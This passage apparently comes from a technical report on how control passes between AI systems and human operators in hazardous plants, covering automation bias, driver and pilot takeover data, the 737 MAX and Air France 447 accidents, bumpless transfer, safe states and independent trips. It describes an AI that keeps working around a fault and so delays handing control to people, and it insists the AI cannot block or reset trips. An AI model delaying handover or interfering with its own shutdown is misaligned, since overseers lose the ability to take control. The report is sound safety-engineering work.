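If these effects averaged out, the AI could be biased in about one case in five before the clinicians did worse overall than they would have alone. A trial that reports only average accuracy can therefore make an AI look helpful even though it causes people to make some errors. A dutyholder should ask for the staff's results on the cases that the AI got wrong. According to Stein, controlled studies consistently find that clinicians change a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. In another experiment, junior doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48%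 when researchers made the system give wrong readings.

Experts are less prone to this bias than novices, but not immune. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. Interviews and questionnaires are therefore weak evidence that operators will challenge an AI. Reliability can make the bias worse, because people who find that a system is nearly always right come to see checking as wasted effort. Stein gives the example of a 95% accurate review aid whose most serious errors may come after its users have stopped looking for them.

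Operators can also trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bye uses the term "miscalibrated trust" both for trusting a system that gives wrong answers and for distrusting one that is always right. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. Some distrust is reasonable, though, when most handover requests are false, as with the hourly monitor.

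Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea for keeping operators alert, in which a language model would give them good and bad advice in random order so that they had to think about every suggestion. Bainbridge warned against a similar scheme in 1983, because operators will stop trusting a computer that is made to fail more often than it otherwise would. This objection rules out the idea in a live control room, where bad advice could also do direct harm. It is weaker in a simulator, where crews can be given wrong advice as part of their training.

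### How quickly drivers take over

Far more takeover data comes from automated cars than from nuclear plants. In conditional automation, the car drives itself and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and the overall average was 2.72 seconds.

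Takeover times were shorter in real cars, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Much of the difference may be because test drivers expect a failure. If so, these figures are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors that affect takeover time. Some typical averages from the experiments they collected are:

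| Situation | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Younger drivers, no other task, light traffic | 2.6 seconds |
| Younger drivers, no other task, dense traffic | 3.5 seconds |
| Younger drivers, phone conversation, dense traffic | 3.7 seconds |
| Younger drivers, reading, light traffic, no urgency | 3.6 seconds |
| Older drivers, reading, light traffic, no urgency | 4.3 seconds |

Dense traffic added about a second, while a phone conversation added much less. The effect of age was inconsistent, since the experiment that varied traffic found no significant difference between older and younger drivers. The form of the request also matters. In another experiment, drivers on the phone took 2.6 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 2.1 seconds when a sound came with it.

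Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. Takeover times have a long tail, like the crew response times assumed for the slow plant. For the older drivers who were reading, the standard deviation was 1.8 seconds. If their times are skewed in the same way, about one in 12 would need more than seven seconds, a common time budget in the experiments. But people respond faster when they see danger, so fewer might be late in an emergency.

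Drivers can react quickly and still take over poorly. Liang and colleagues note that the time drivers take to get physically ready, for instance by putting their hands on the wheel, varies little between situations. This step seems to be largely a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer. In one experiment, drivers given seven seconds' notice began to act after 2.9 seconds on average but still understood the situation poorly. Drivers given more notice tend to start later and drive better once they do. A test that scores designs by how quickly drivers first act could therefore favour the worse design.

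Liang and colleagues compare typical takeover times with the time budgets that researchers recommend. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to act, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds, more than two-thirds of the total, to complete the manoeuvre safely. Very long budgets may bring little further improvement, and a driver who sees no hazard may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

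### From a lone driver to a control room crew

The long tail of takeover times and the gap between acting and acting well probably apply to plant operators too, because both come from the time people need to understand a situation. But the times measured in drivers do not carry over to plants. A driver can usually see the hazard and respond using familiar controls, while a reactor operator has to infer the hazard from instruments and may need to respond in a way the crew has only practised in a simulator.

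In other ways, the crew is better placed to take over. Its members are on duty, they have trained for many faults, and they have written procedures to follow. Most of them also watch a plant that changes far more slowly than traffic does. If one person makes a mistake, a colleague can catch it.

That last advantage is less dependable than it sounds. Stein reports experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag, possibly because each member assumed somebody else had checked. In a Halden study of control room crews, Bye found that the role of shift technical adviser, which is meant to give the crew an independent view, did not work as intended, according to slides published by NRC. The adviser had a better overview when watching the crew on video from another room without taking part.

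Training can make the problem worse. In 2003, crews of the US Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, killing three people, after the system misidentified the planes as threats. Stein cites an investigation that blamed unwarranted trust in the system and training that put too little emphasis on independently checking its classifications. The crews had colleagues and procedures, but checking took effort and time they could hardly spare.

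A trained nuclear crew can also make a simple slip during the takeover. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) cite a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US power station. Staff did not finish switching the control rods from automatic to manual control, and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds. Mascherona and colleagues conclude that an inadequate takeover, whether late, incomplete or unnecessary, is a major hazard in its own right.

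Regulators have long had to rely on research from other fields. The NRC acknowledges that much of the basis for its human factors guidance comes from fields such as aviation and defence. This research can show what is likely to go wrong in a handover, but not how long a particular crew will take to take over.

### "Immediate" action on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest case of a design that relied on an untested assumption about takeover. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI. Skraaning points out that it worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable because its input was wrong.

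According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assessed this hazard on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, take "immediate action" to counter it, and follow the procedure they had memorised. This was consistent with guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Because of these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second mildest of four categories, and the rating determined how much protection the design needed.

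Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS controlled) and its direct effects on the aircraft. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and the instruments show conflicting speeds and altitudes. The pilots therefore had to interpret several warnings that called for different procedures, rather than the single problem presented in the simulator.

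Reaction time can be a poor measure of how well a person takes over, as the flight recorder data from Ethiopia show. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct the movement about three seconds after it stopped. That was fairly quick, but the correction only partly restored the aircraft's balance. Five seconds after it ended, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew then discussed the switches that cut off power to the stabiliser motor and apparently used them, which was the right procedure, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The recorded data suggest that the motor had power again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then made one more nose-down movement, from which the aircraft did not recover.

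Boeing concluded that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently. It stopped, then started again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. In the Indonesian accident it did this more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few corrections fell short.

On the flight before the Indonesian accident, a third crew successfully handled the same fault in the same aircraft. After several nose-down movements, they cut off the motor, restored it, saw the problem return, cut it off again, and flew to their destination with manual trim. In the terms of the NRC's fire guidance, the takeover was feasible but not reliable. A single demonstration with that crew could have supported Boeing's assumption.

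Better instructions did not prevent the second crash. In November 2018, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure that told pilots to cut off the motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure should consider every alert that could accompany it. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for checking such assumptions. When it announced the recommendations, NTSB stressed that it was not analysing the actions of the pilots in the accidents, which were a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

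The equivalent test for an AI-supported function is to fail the sensor and let the simulator produce every alarm and false display that would follow. If the crew are only told "the AI has failed", the exercise leaves those effects out, which was Boeing's mistake. "Immediate" is also useless as a design figure because nobody can compare it with the time available.

### Does better design solve the problem?

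Many designers reply that these failures come from bad automation, and that operators would take over well if they could see what the system was doing. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe argue in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020) that operators must be able to understand and predict the automation's behaviour. In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (2022), the same researchers called the 737 MAX a catastrophic failure of transparency. The NTSB has partly supported this view by recommending displays that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts sound at once.

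Experiments give limited support for making automation transparent to operators. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped operators when the automation controlled individual components. The benefit did not reappear in their third experiment, where the automation took over the steps of a procedure. They advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent, the kind many AI developers want to build.

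Another approach is adaptive automation, which does more or less as circumstances change. In a review of the research, NRC found that it generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also seemed to help them notice failures and recover from them, although few studies had examined this.

The disagreement may be partly about what the operator can see. Bye distinguishes transparency about the automation's inner workings from transparency about its purpose and the reasons for its conclusions. He doubts that AI can offer the first but thinks the second may be achievable. The medical results cast doubt on the second too, because explanations did not reliably stop clinicians from following biased advice.

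Operators may get more help from information that does not come through the AI. Suppose the AI in the slow plant shuts the valve because its thermometer reads too low. If it explains that the liquid is cool, the explanation is faithful to its reasoning but will still mislead the operator. A display that shows the valve position next to both thermometer readings gives the operator a reason to doubt the AI.

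## How is control passed to a person and later given back?

An operator with good reason to doubt the AI still has to take control of the valve from it without upsetting the plant. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list questions that designers can use to test their handover arrangements. These include how the AI or the operator will recognise that a person needs to step in, how control will pass between them, and when and how control may return to the AI afterwards. The regulators also suggest that training may need to cover taking control from the AI, correcting it and restoring it. Their list is neither a requirement nor official guidance, but a design is incomplete until it answers all of these questions.

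### The steps of a handover

Suppose the AI in the slow plant has shut the cooling valve because its thermometer reads too low. A monitor detects 30 minutes later that the two thermometers give different readings, and it sounds an alarm that signals the operator to take over.

The request should give the operator enough information to act on. Adelard recommends telling operators, in terms they already use, the system's present state, any recent changes and the conditions it was working under. Here it would be enough to say that the valve has been shut for 30 minutes, the second thermometer reads 0.9 °C above normal, and the liquid will reach its limit in about five hours. The five-hour estimate lets the operator judge whether there is time to investigate.

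The operator then acknowledges the request. Pressing a button doesn't prove that the operator has checked the valve position, since they may press it just to stop the noise. It is better to have them read the position aloud or type it in, because they have to look at it to do so.

Next, authority over the valve has to pass to the operator. A switch should disconnect the AI's output and connect the operator's control, so that exactly one of them is always connected to the valve. The operator must be able to use the switch at any time, even if the monitor has not signalled a handover.

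Finally, a display confirms who has control. It should read this directly from the switch, because faulty software may report a transfer that never happened. It would also reveal an incomplete transfer like the one at Arkansas Nuclear One, where staff had not fully switched the control rods to manual.

What the AI should do until a person takes over depends on why it is giving up control. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat handover as a more general form of shutdown, because a system that stops controlling a car or an aircraft can put people in danger. They suggest that a safe shutdown should leave the system in a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. If the tank is low but the AI is working properly, the AI can keep controlling the valve until the operator confirms the transfer. If the AI itself is suspect,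 separate equipment should move the valve to a safe setting, because freezing it where the AI left it would keep it shut.

### If nobody answers

The designers must decide in advance how long the system waits for an answer and what happens if none comes. In the slow plant, the alarm might sound in the control room first and call the shift supervisor after 5 minutes. After 15 minutes without a confirmed transfer, separate equipment would put the plant in a safe state. The liquid would still be hours from its limit, but an unanswered alarm suggests that something else is wrong, such as a broken loudspeaker or an injured operator.

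The timer should run on equipment that does not depend on the AI. It should keep running after the acknowledgement and stop only when the transfer is complete. Otherwise, an operator who silences the alarm and is then called away would cancel the plant's last protection.

In the fast plant, automatic action has to begin within 64 seconds of the fault to leave the valve time to reopen. Waiting that long for the operator to answer would use up the whole margin, so the equipment should act first and notify the operator afterwards.

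A plant can also improve its chances of a successful handover by calling someone else. Critch and Krueger describe Electric Elves, an office assistant that a group of researchers used for six months to arrange meetings and order meals. Its model weighed how good each person's decision was likely to be, how likely that person was to reply by a given time, and how much harm the delay would do. Plant designers can use the same three quantities to draw up a fixed calling order. They should not let an AI work out the order during an emergency, since the AI may be what has failed.

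### Why a valve can jump

A change of controller can disturb the plant even when both controllers are sound. Suppose the AI in either cooling plant is holding the valve 60% open, which balances the heater, but somebody left the manual dial at 20%. When the operator switches to manual, the valve closes to 20%, which cuts cooling by two-thirds if cooling is proportional to the opening. The slow plant warms by a little over 1 °C an hour, which the operator can easily correct, but the fast plant reaches its limit in about two minutes.

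Bumpless transfer prevents such jumps. The inactive controller continuously tracks the actual valve position, so it starts from there when it takes over. In this example, the manual dial would follow the AI's output and be at 60% at transfer.

The same problem arises when a person hands control back to an automatic controller. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* demonstrates this with a simulated heater. An operator holds it at 50% power by hand, then switches on a controller that has not been tracking. The controller can control the heater, but most process operators would find the disturbance during the switchover unacceptable.

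The cause is the controller's stored correction, which it builds up from past errors. Suppose a simple controller in the slow plant opens the valve by 5 percentage points for each degree above the target temperature, then adds its stored correction. The correction grows by 1 point a minute for each degree of error. The controller had stored 40 points when the operator took over. Half an hour later, the operator has the valve at 70% and the liquid is 2 °C too warm, as it has been throughout. What happens at the switch depends on what the controller did during that half hour:

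| Controller's behaviour during manual control | Stored correction | Valve opening it calls for | Effect at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its old correction | 40 points | 50% | Valve closes by 20 points |
| Went on adding up the error | 100 points | 110%, so fully open | Valve opens by 30 points |
| Tracked the operator's setting | 60 points | 70% | No jump |

The tracking controller resets its correction to 60 points (70 minus 10) just before it takes over. It then opens the valve by about 2 points a minute because the liquid is still too warm.

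*PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* adds two more conditions. The target should follow the measured value during manual control, as a car's cruise control adopts the current speed when the driver presses "set". The plant should also be at or very near a steady state. In the slow plant, however, following the measured value would make the controller hold the liquid 2 °C too warm until someone lowered the target.

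A neural network that turns current readings directly into a valve position may have no stored correction to reset. Engineers could instead add a temporary offset to its output. If the network outputs 50% when the valve is at 70%, the offset starts at 20 percentage points and fades to zero over about ten minutes.

### Planned, emergency and partial handovers

Bumpless transfer suits a planned handover, such as one before maintenance, when the AI is working properly and the plant is steady. In an emergency, it can preserve the error that made the handover necessary. If the AI has wrongly shut the valve and the manual dial tracks the valve, the operator will take over with the valve shut and no jump to alert them. The valve should first move to its safe minimum opening, even though this disturbs the plant, and the manual dial should start from there.

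A handover can also be full or partial. In a full handover, the AI stops influencing the plant. In a partial one, it gives up some of its authority, perhaps dropping from limited control to advice in Adelard's terms. For example, the operator might take over the valve while the AI continues to recommend flows. This saves the operator work, but the recommendations may rest on the same false thermometer reading that caused the handover. The AI should therefore keep only the jobs that don't depend on whatever has failed.

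### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic, abruptly leaving two co-pilots in control. BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, described the flight in its 2012 final report. The autopilot followed conventional rules and was not AI. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the measured speeds no longer agreed. The automatic thrust control disconnected after the autopilot, and the pilot flying said "I have the controls". The aircraft crashed four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

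The acknowledgement was prompt and clear, but the information was poor. The screens showed the consequences of the failure, such as the loss of the autopilot, but not that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. Messages replaced one another quickly, and reading them took attention away from flying.

Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other pilot said that they had lost the speeds. The crew therefore knew the essential fact, but neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. A message naming the fault might have prompted them to, but it would have had to do so quickly, because the pilot flying was already raising the nose sharply and the aircraft left its flight envelope in less than a minute.

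The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings lost much of their lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped because the measured speed had become too low for the system to treat its data as valid. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot seems to have reacted by raising the nose.

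This was also a partial handover. The autopilot had disconnected, but the flight directors, crossbars on the main display that show a pilot how to steer, remained engaged. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times as the readings changed, and their mode changed too. BEA reasons that the bars seemed more credible because they came back, and that they may have influenced how the pilot flying responded to the stall warning.

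Earlier crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight paths. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities believed the risk was under control, partly because a procedure existed, but crews had repeatedly failed to use it. A record of successful takeovers is therefore weak evidence that a risk is under control unless someone also finds out how the crews succeeded.

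### Knowing who and what is in control

Mode confusion occurs when a person is mistaken about what the automation is doing or how the controls will respond. On flight 447, the controls began responding differently just as the autopilot disconnected. The pilot had to correct every disturbance in roll by hand, while in pitch the aircraft would still stay practically level by itself. One BEA hypothesis is that difficulty in combining the two kinds of control contributed to the strong nose-up inputs.

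A plant could have a similar problem if the "manual" button on the valve panel only suspended the AI for ten minutes. An operator who did not know this would later find the valve moving unexpectedly. The handover switch is safer if it only changes who commands the valve, and if manual control lasts until someone ends it.

Crew members can also be confused about which of them is in control. Critch and Krueger warn that a method for handing control of a car to one driver may not work for handing an airspace to several air traffic controllers, who must also coordinate with each other. Coordination can be hard even for two people, as it was on flight 447. The captain had left to rest minutes before the autopilot disconnected, implicitly leaving the less experienced co-pilot in charge. The more experienced co-pilot gradually took the lead without anyone saying so. He briefly took over the controls,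 and the other co-pilot took them back almost at once without announcing it. Later, both moved their sidesticks at the same time.

In a control room, everyone should hear the handover request, but only one person should be able to accept it for each function, and that person should say aloud that they have accepted. The supervisor can then give the others different jobs, such as watching a second thermometer. If the AI was running four cooling loops, the crew needs to agree on who controls each one.

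### Longer notice and a ready operator

A system that can foresee the need for a handover can plan it rather than hand over in an emergency. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for self-driving cars. A planning program simulates where the car's decisions will lead, and a second program uses formal rules to rate how dangerous the predicted situations are. If the car is heading for a situation it cannot handle, the planner first looks for a way to avoid it. If it finds none, the car asks the driver to take over earlier than it otherwise would.

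Wiehr and colleagues also designed a driving simulator experiment in which each driver would experience four kinds of handover, all with a beep at the moment of takeover. One would have only the beep, one would add an earlier request, one would add an explanation afterwards, and one would give both a request and an explanation before the beep. This design could separate the benefit of longer notice from that of an explanation, but the 2020 paper is a proposal and reports no results.

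The idea carries over most easily to gradual changes in a plant. If the slow plant's tank holds 100 tonnes and leaks 2 tonnes an hour, it will reach the 80-tonne edge of the operational envelope in ten hours, so a simple program could give the crew most of a shift's notice. But the forecast assumes a steady leak. If the leak grew to 10 tonnes an hour after two hours, the remaining eight hours would shrink to about an hour and a half, so the plant still needs the fixed trigger at 80 tonnes. Forecasting is also little help when the AI relies on a false reading, because the forecast will be wrong too.

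Letting the planner look for ways to avoid a handover requires care in a plant, because an AI that keeps working around a problem, such as the clogged cooling pipes, delays handing control to a person.

Longer notice helps little if the person receiving it is overloaded or asleep. Wiehr and colleagues mention earlier research that assessed people's vigilance with questionnaires and with sensors for heart rate, eye movement and skin conductance. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates readiness with a computer model of the operator. Its system is meant to support nuclear crews as they follow procedures on screen. One part predicts workload and the time each task needs by simulating how an operator searches the displays, remembers and acts. Another uses a language model and the NRC's IDHEAS method to estimate the chance of a mistake. If the combined risk is low, the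 system may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the system may only make suggestions, which an operator has to approve.

In a simulated reactor shutdown, the model estimated one operator's workload at 56 out of 100 and the other two operators' at 33 and 37. A system with such estimates could send a handover request to a less busy operator, although that person may know less about the part of the plant with the problem.

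The evidence is thin. The participants were three or six graduate students (the paper gives both numbers), and they did not take over from a failed AI. The risk estimate can take up to 150 seconds, and the fast plant would pass its limit before then. The model also assumes that the time people need varies little (a sigma of 0.28, which NRC guidance recommends for actions inside the control room). With that spread, the slow plant's crew would have a 0.2% chance of being late when 88 minutes are available, compared with 16% under the wider spread assumed earlier. The narrow spread may suit a written procedure, but it would greatly overstate how ready a crew is for an unfamiliar fault.

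The rule for high risk is also questionable for handover. It protects the operator's authority, but it gives an overloaded person more decisions to make. If a readiness check shows that the operator cannot cope, the request should go to someone else or the plant should go to a safe state. Xiao and colleagues plan to add eye tracking and brain signals, which would at least measure the actual person. Until such measures are shown to work, asking the operator to read back the valve position is a simpler check that doesn't need a model of the mind.

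### Giving control back

On flight 447, a pilot had to press a button to re-engage the autopilot, but the flight directors came back on by themselves. The BEA questions whether that automatic return was suitable. In a hazardous plant, an AI should never resume control just because its readings look normal again, since an intermittent fault can leave them looking normal for a while.

Before control is given back, someone must first have found and corrected the cause of the handover. This is easy after a planned handover for maintenance. After a failure, the crew needs to know whether the thermometer is working again or has been replaced, and whether other equipment shares the fault. Adelard recommends that users be able to return the AI to an earlier, trusted state. If engineers retrain the AI instead, they have to retest it as a new component.

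Sometimes nobody will find the cause. The dutyholder could then keep the AI out of the conditions in which it failed, or let it run with its output disconnected while staff compare its decisions with their own. Such a trial can show whether a frequent fault is still there, but it is unlikely to reveal a rare one. An AI that fails once in 10,000 hours on average has less than a 2% chance of failing during a week's trial.

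The plant must also be back inside the operational envelope by some margin. If the AI both gives up and may resume control at 80 tonnes, small changes in level could repeatedly switch control of the valve between the AI and the operator. Requiring the level to reach 85 tonnes before the AI resumes control would prevent this.

The last condition is an explicit decision by a named person. An operator could make this decision after a routine handover, but after a failure a supervisor should also agree, because a tired operator has a strong motive to give the work back. The return can wait until the plant is steady and the shift change is over, unless leaving the valve in manual is dangerous.

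The return then follows the same steps as the handover, including tracking and confirmation. The operator also has to check for changes that the AI cannot detect. For example, if someone opened a bypass pipe by hand during the emergency and no sensor detects it, the AI will take over a plant that behaves differently than it did before the handover.

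## When must the plant go to a safe stable state, and what is that state?

Some handovers fail because nobody answers or because the plant changes faster than people can act. Equipment then has to put the plant in a state that stays safe until people can take over. Designers need to define that state carefully, because a reactor that has been shut down can still be only hours from an accident.

### Controlled states and safe states

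In its safety glossary, the IAEA distinguishes two states that a nuclear plant may reach after something has gone wrong. In a controlled state, the plant can perform its fundamental safety functions for long enough to reach a safe state. In a safe state, the reactor is subcritical, meaning its chain reaction cannot sustain itself, and the plant can keep those functions stable "for a long time". IAEA slides list both terms as new definitions in SSR-2/1, the agency's requirements for reactor design.

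The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants, IEC 61511, defines a safe state more loosely, as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", where safety means freedom from unacceptable risk (IEC, 2003). IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, has almost the same definition but refers to the "equipment under control" instead of the process. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *A few reminders about IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 standards* notes the same difference in how the two standards define functional safety.

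| Term | What the plant must achieve | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state (IAEA) | It can perform the fundamental safety functions | Long enough to reach a safe state |
| Safe state (IAEA) | The same, with the reactor subcritical | A long time |
| Safe state (IEC 61511) | Freedom from unacceptable risk | Not specified |

The missing duration matters because, as IEC adds, some processes are safe only while something continuously controls them, and they may need that control briefly or indefinitely. The slow cooling plant is safe with the heater on and the valve fully open, but only as long as cooling water flows. It is also safe with the heater off, and stays safe even with no one there. Both states satisfy the IEC definition, but only the second is clearly a safe stable state.

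A state that is safe for one safety function may make a different hazardous event more likely, according to a note in a technical report on reliability in the oil and gas industry, which IADC Lexicon's *Safe State* reproduces. If the liquid in the slow plant set solid when it cooled, switching off the heater would prevent overheating but might block the pipes. The designers would then need a small separate heater to keep the liquid just warm enough to flow.

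### Why a shut-down reactor still needs cooling

A reactor has no switch that stops all its heat. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, continue to decay and give off heat. In 1948 the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximate formula for this decay heat. One common version is

P ÷ P<sub>0</sub> = 0.0622 × [t<sup>−0.2</sup> − (t + T)<sup>−0.2</sup>]

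P is the decay heat and P<sub>0</sub> is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown. T is how long the reactor had been running and t is the time since it shut down, both in seconds.

Take a large reactor that has run at 3,000 megawatts of thermal power for a year, which is about 31.6 million seconds. An hour after shutdown, the first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The difference is about 0.163, and multiplying it by 0.0622 gives 1.0%, or 30 megawatts. The same calculation for other times gives:

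| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.7% | 112 megawatts |
| 1 minute | 2.5% | 76 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 megawatts |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 megawatts |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 megawatts |

Textbooks give slightly different constants, and a safety case would need more detailed data, but the scale is clear. Thirty megawatts can boil away over 13 kilograms of water a second. Removing the decay heat by boiling would take roughly 300 tonnes of water in the first eight hours and 700 tonnes in the first day.

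The IAEA defines a controlled state and a safe state separately because a reactor's cooling may be only temporary. On these figures, a tripped reactor whose pumps draw on a 300-tonne tank is in a controlled state for about eight hours. It reaches a safe state when the crew has started a cooling system that can run for weeks, such as one that passes the heat to a river.

At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled the power supplies and cooling, and all three cores melted. An AI that helps to run a reactor's cooling must therefore keep working after the reactor shuts down, or something else must take over the cooling.

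### Four conditions that rule out a handover

A successful takeover needs enough time, a person to do it, a way for that person to tell what to do, and a plant that is still safe enough to wait. If any one of these is missing, equipment should act first:

1. The time available is shorter than the time required.
2. No qualified person is present, or nobody responds.
3. Nobody can check the AI's output before it causes harm.
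4. The plant has left its safe region.

For the first condition, designers should use a time that nearly every crew can meet, not the typical response time.

The second covers both an empty control room and one where the person present lacks the training or is busy with another alarm. The timer that waits for a completed transfer covers these cases too.

The third has an exception when an operator cannot tell whether the AI is right but knows an action that is safe either way. In the slow plant, opening the cooling valve fully is safe whether or not the AI has misread the temperature, so the operator can still take over while the second thermometer is away for repair. Someone watching an AI sort waste too quickly to follow has no such action, so the line has to stop before anyone can check the sorting.

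The fourth overrides the others. If the temperature reaches the trip setting, the heater should switch off even during a well-judged takeover by an operator, because the operator might be wrong about how much time remains.

The two invented plants show how the conditions work:

| Situation | Condition met | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow plant, full tank, alarm after 30 minutes | None: 298 minutes are available and people typically need 40 | Hand over |
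| Slow plant, 20 tonnes in the tank, alarm after 30 minutes | The first: 20 minutes are available | Switch off the heater |
| Slow plant, no transfer within 15 minutes of the alarm | The second | Switch off the heater |
| Slow plant, liquid 9 °C above normal | The fourth | Switch off the heater |
| Fast plant, any loss of cooling | The first: 54 seconds are available | Switch off the heater, then tell the operator |

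Designers can settle the first and third conditions largely in advance by working out whether a takeover is feasible in each part of the operational envelope. The second and fourth can arise at any moment, so the plant needs a timer and a trip that are always active.

The trip must begin before the liquid reaches the temperature limit, because the temperature keeps rising while the equipment shuts down. In the fast plant the liquid warms by 0.12 °C a second. If the equipment takes four seconds to respond and heat left in the heater adds another 1 °C after it switches off, the temperature rises by about 1.5 °C after the trip begins. With a further 2 °C allowed for thermometer error, the trip must begin by 6.5 °C above normal, so 6 °C is a sensible setting. The liquid reaches that temperature 50 seconds after the cooling stops. The slow plant warms so gradually that a trip at 9 °C still leaves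 35 minutes before the limit, provided the thermometer is accurate to well within 1 °C.

### A route that does not need the AI

An AI may fail without detecting its own failure, so the plant must be able to reach a safe state without any action or approval by the AI. If the safety case is to rest on conventional systems, as Bye suggests, those systems must carry out every step from detecting the danger to removing it.

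The IAEA glossary is a useful checklist for judging whether a trip is independent of the AI. It defines a reactor's protection system as the system that senses an abnormal condition and automatically starts the response, including everything from the sensors to the terminals of the actuation devices. A complete safety system also includes the equipment that carries out the action and the services it needs, such as electricity, cooling and lubrication. A trip that has its own logic but shares the AI's thermometer or power supply is not independent of the AI.

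Independence also requires diversity, which a second AI may not reliably provide. Adelard suggests that training a component on the same data in a different order, or on different parts of the data, may provide some diversity, but the effect is unpredictable and engineers would have to test each version separately. Incomplete requirements or incorrect training data could still cause errors in both versions, while a mechanical thermostat is not affected by incorrect training data.

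Simple hardware also helps because engineers can list the ways a thermostat and a switch might fail, then arrange for the most likely failures to stop the plant. The usual method is called de-energise-to-trip. In the cooling plants, an electric current would hold the heater's main switch closed against a spring, and the trip would cut the current so that the spring opens the switch. A power cut, a broken wire or a loose plug would also open the switch, without anyone having to diagnose the fault first.

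A watchdog uses the same principle to protect against a crashed computer. It is a separate device that the computer must reset at regular intervals, and IEC notes that it can switch off a group of outputs to put the process in a safe state. It would detect an AI program that has frozen, but not one that sends the wrong valve position while still resetting the watchdog on time, so the plant needs the temperature trip as well.

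The AI should also be unable to block, delay, cancel or reset the trip. It may be useful to let the AI start one through a one-way connection, since it might detect trouble before the thermostat does.

Independent channels can make protection more dependable without causing many more false trips. Suppose each temperature channel fails to trip on one demand in 100 and trips falsely once in ten years. If the failures are independent and staff repair a falsely tripped channel within a day, the results are:

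| Arrangement | Chance of failing to trip | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | One in 10 years |
| Either of two channels can trip the heater | 1 in 10,000 | One in 5 years |
| Any two of three channels must agree | 3 in 10,000 | One in about 6,000 years |

The good balance that two out of three shows in the last row depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If one channel failure in ten affects all three, the chance of failing to trip rises to about 1 in 800 and false trips occur about once a century. Buying a different type of thermometer may therefore be more useful than buying a fourth identical one.

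Dutyholders should also define these terms in their contracts. The World Nuclear Association found that people in the nuclear industry often have trouble interpreting requirements for diversity, separation and spurious activation, because codes define them differently. If a contract doesn't define "independent", a supplier could run the AI and the trip as separate programs on the same computer and honestly call them independent.

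### Functions that must keep going

A function is fail-safe if its failure leaves the plant in a safe condition. For example, a heater's control is fail-safe if a spring opens the heater's switch when the control fails. A function is fail-operational if it continues after a failure, even if less well. Removing decay heat from reactor fuel has to be fail-operational, because stopping the pumps never leaves the fuel safe. A reactor therefore needs a fail-safe function to shut it down and a fail-operational one to keep it safe afterwards.

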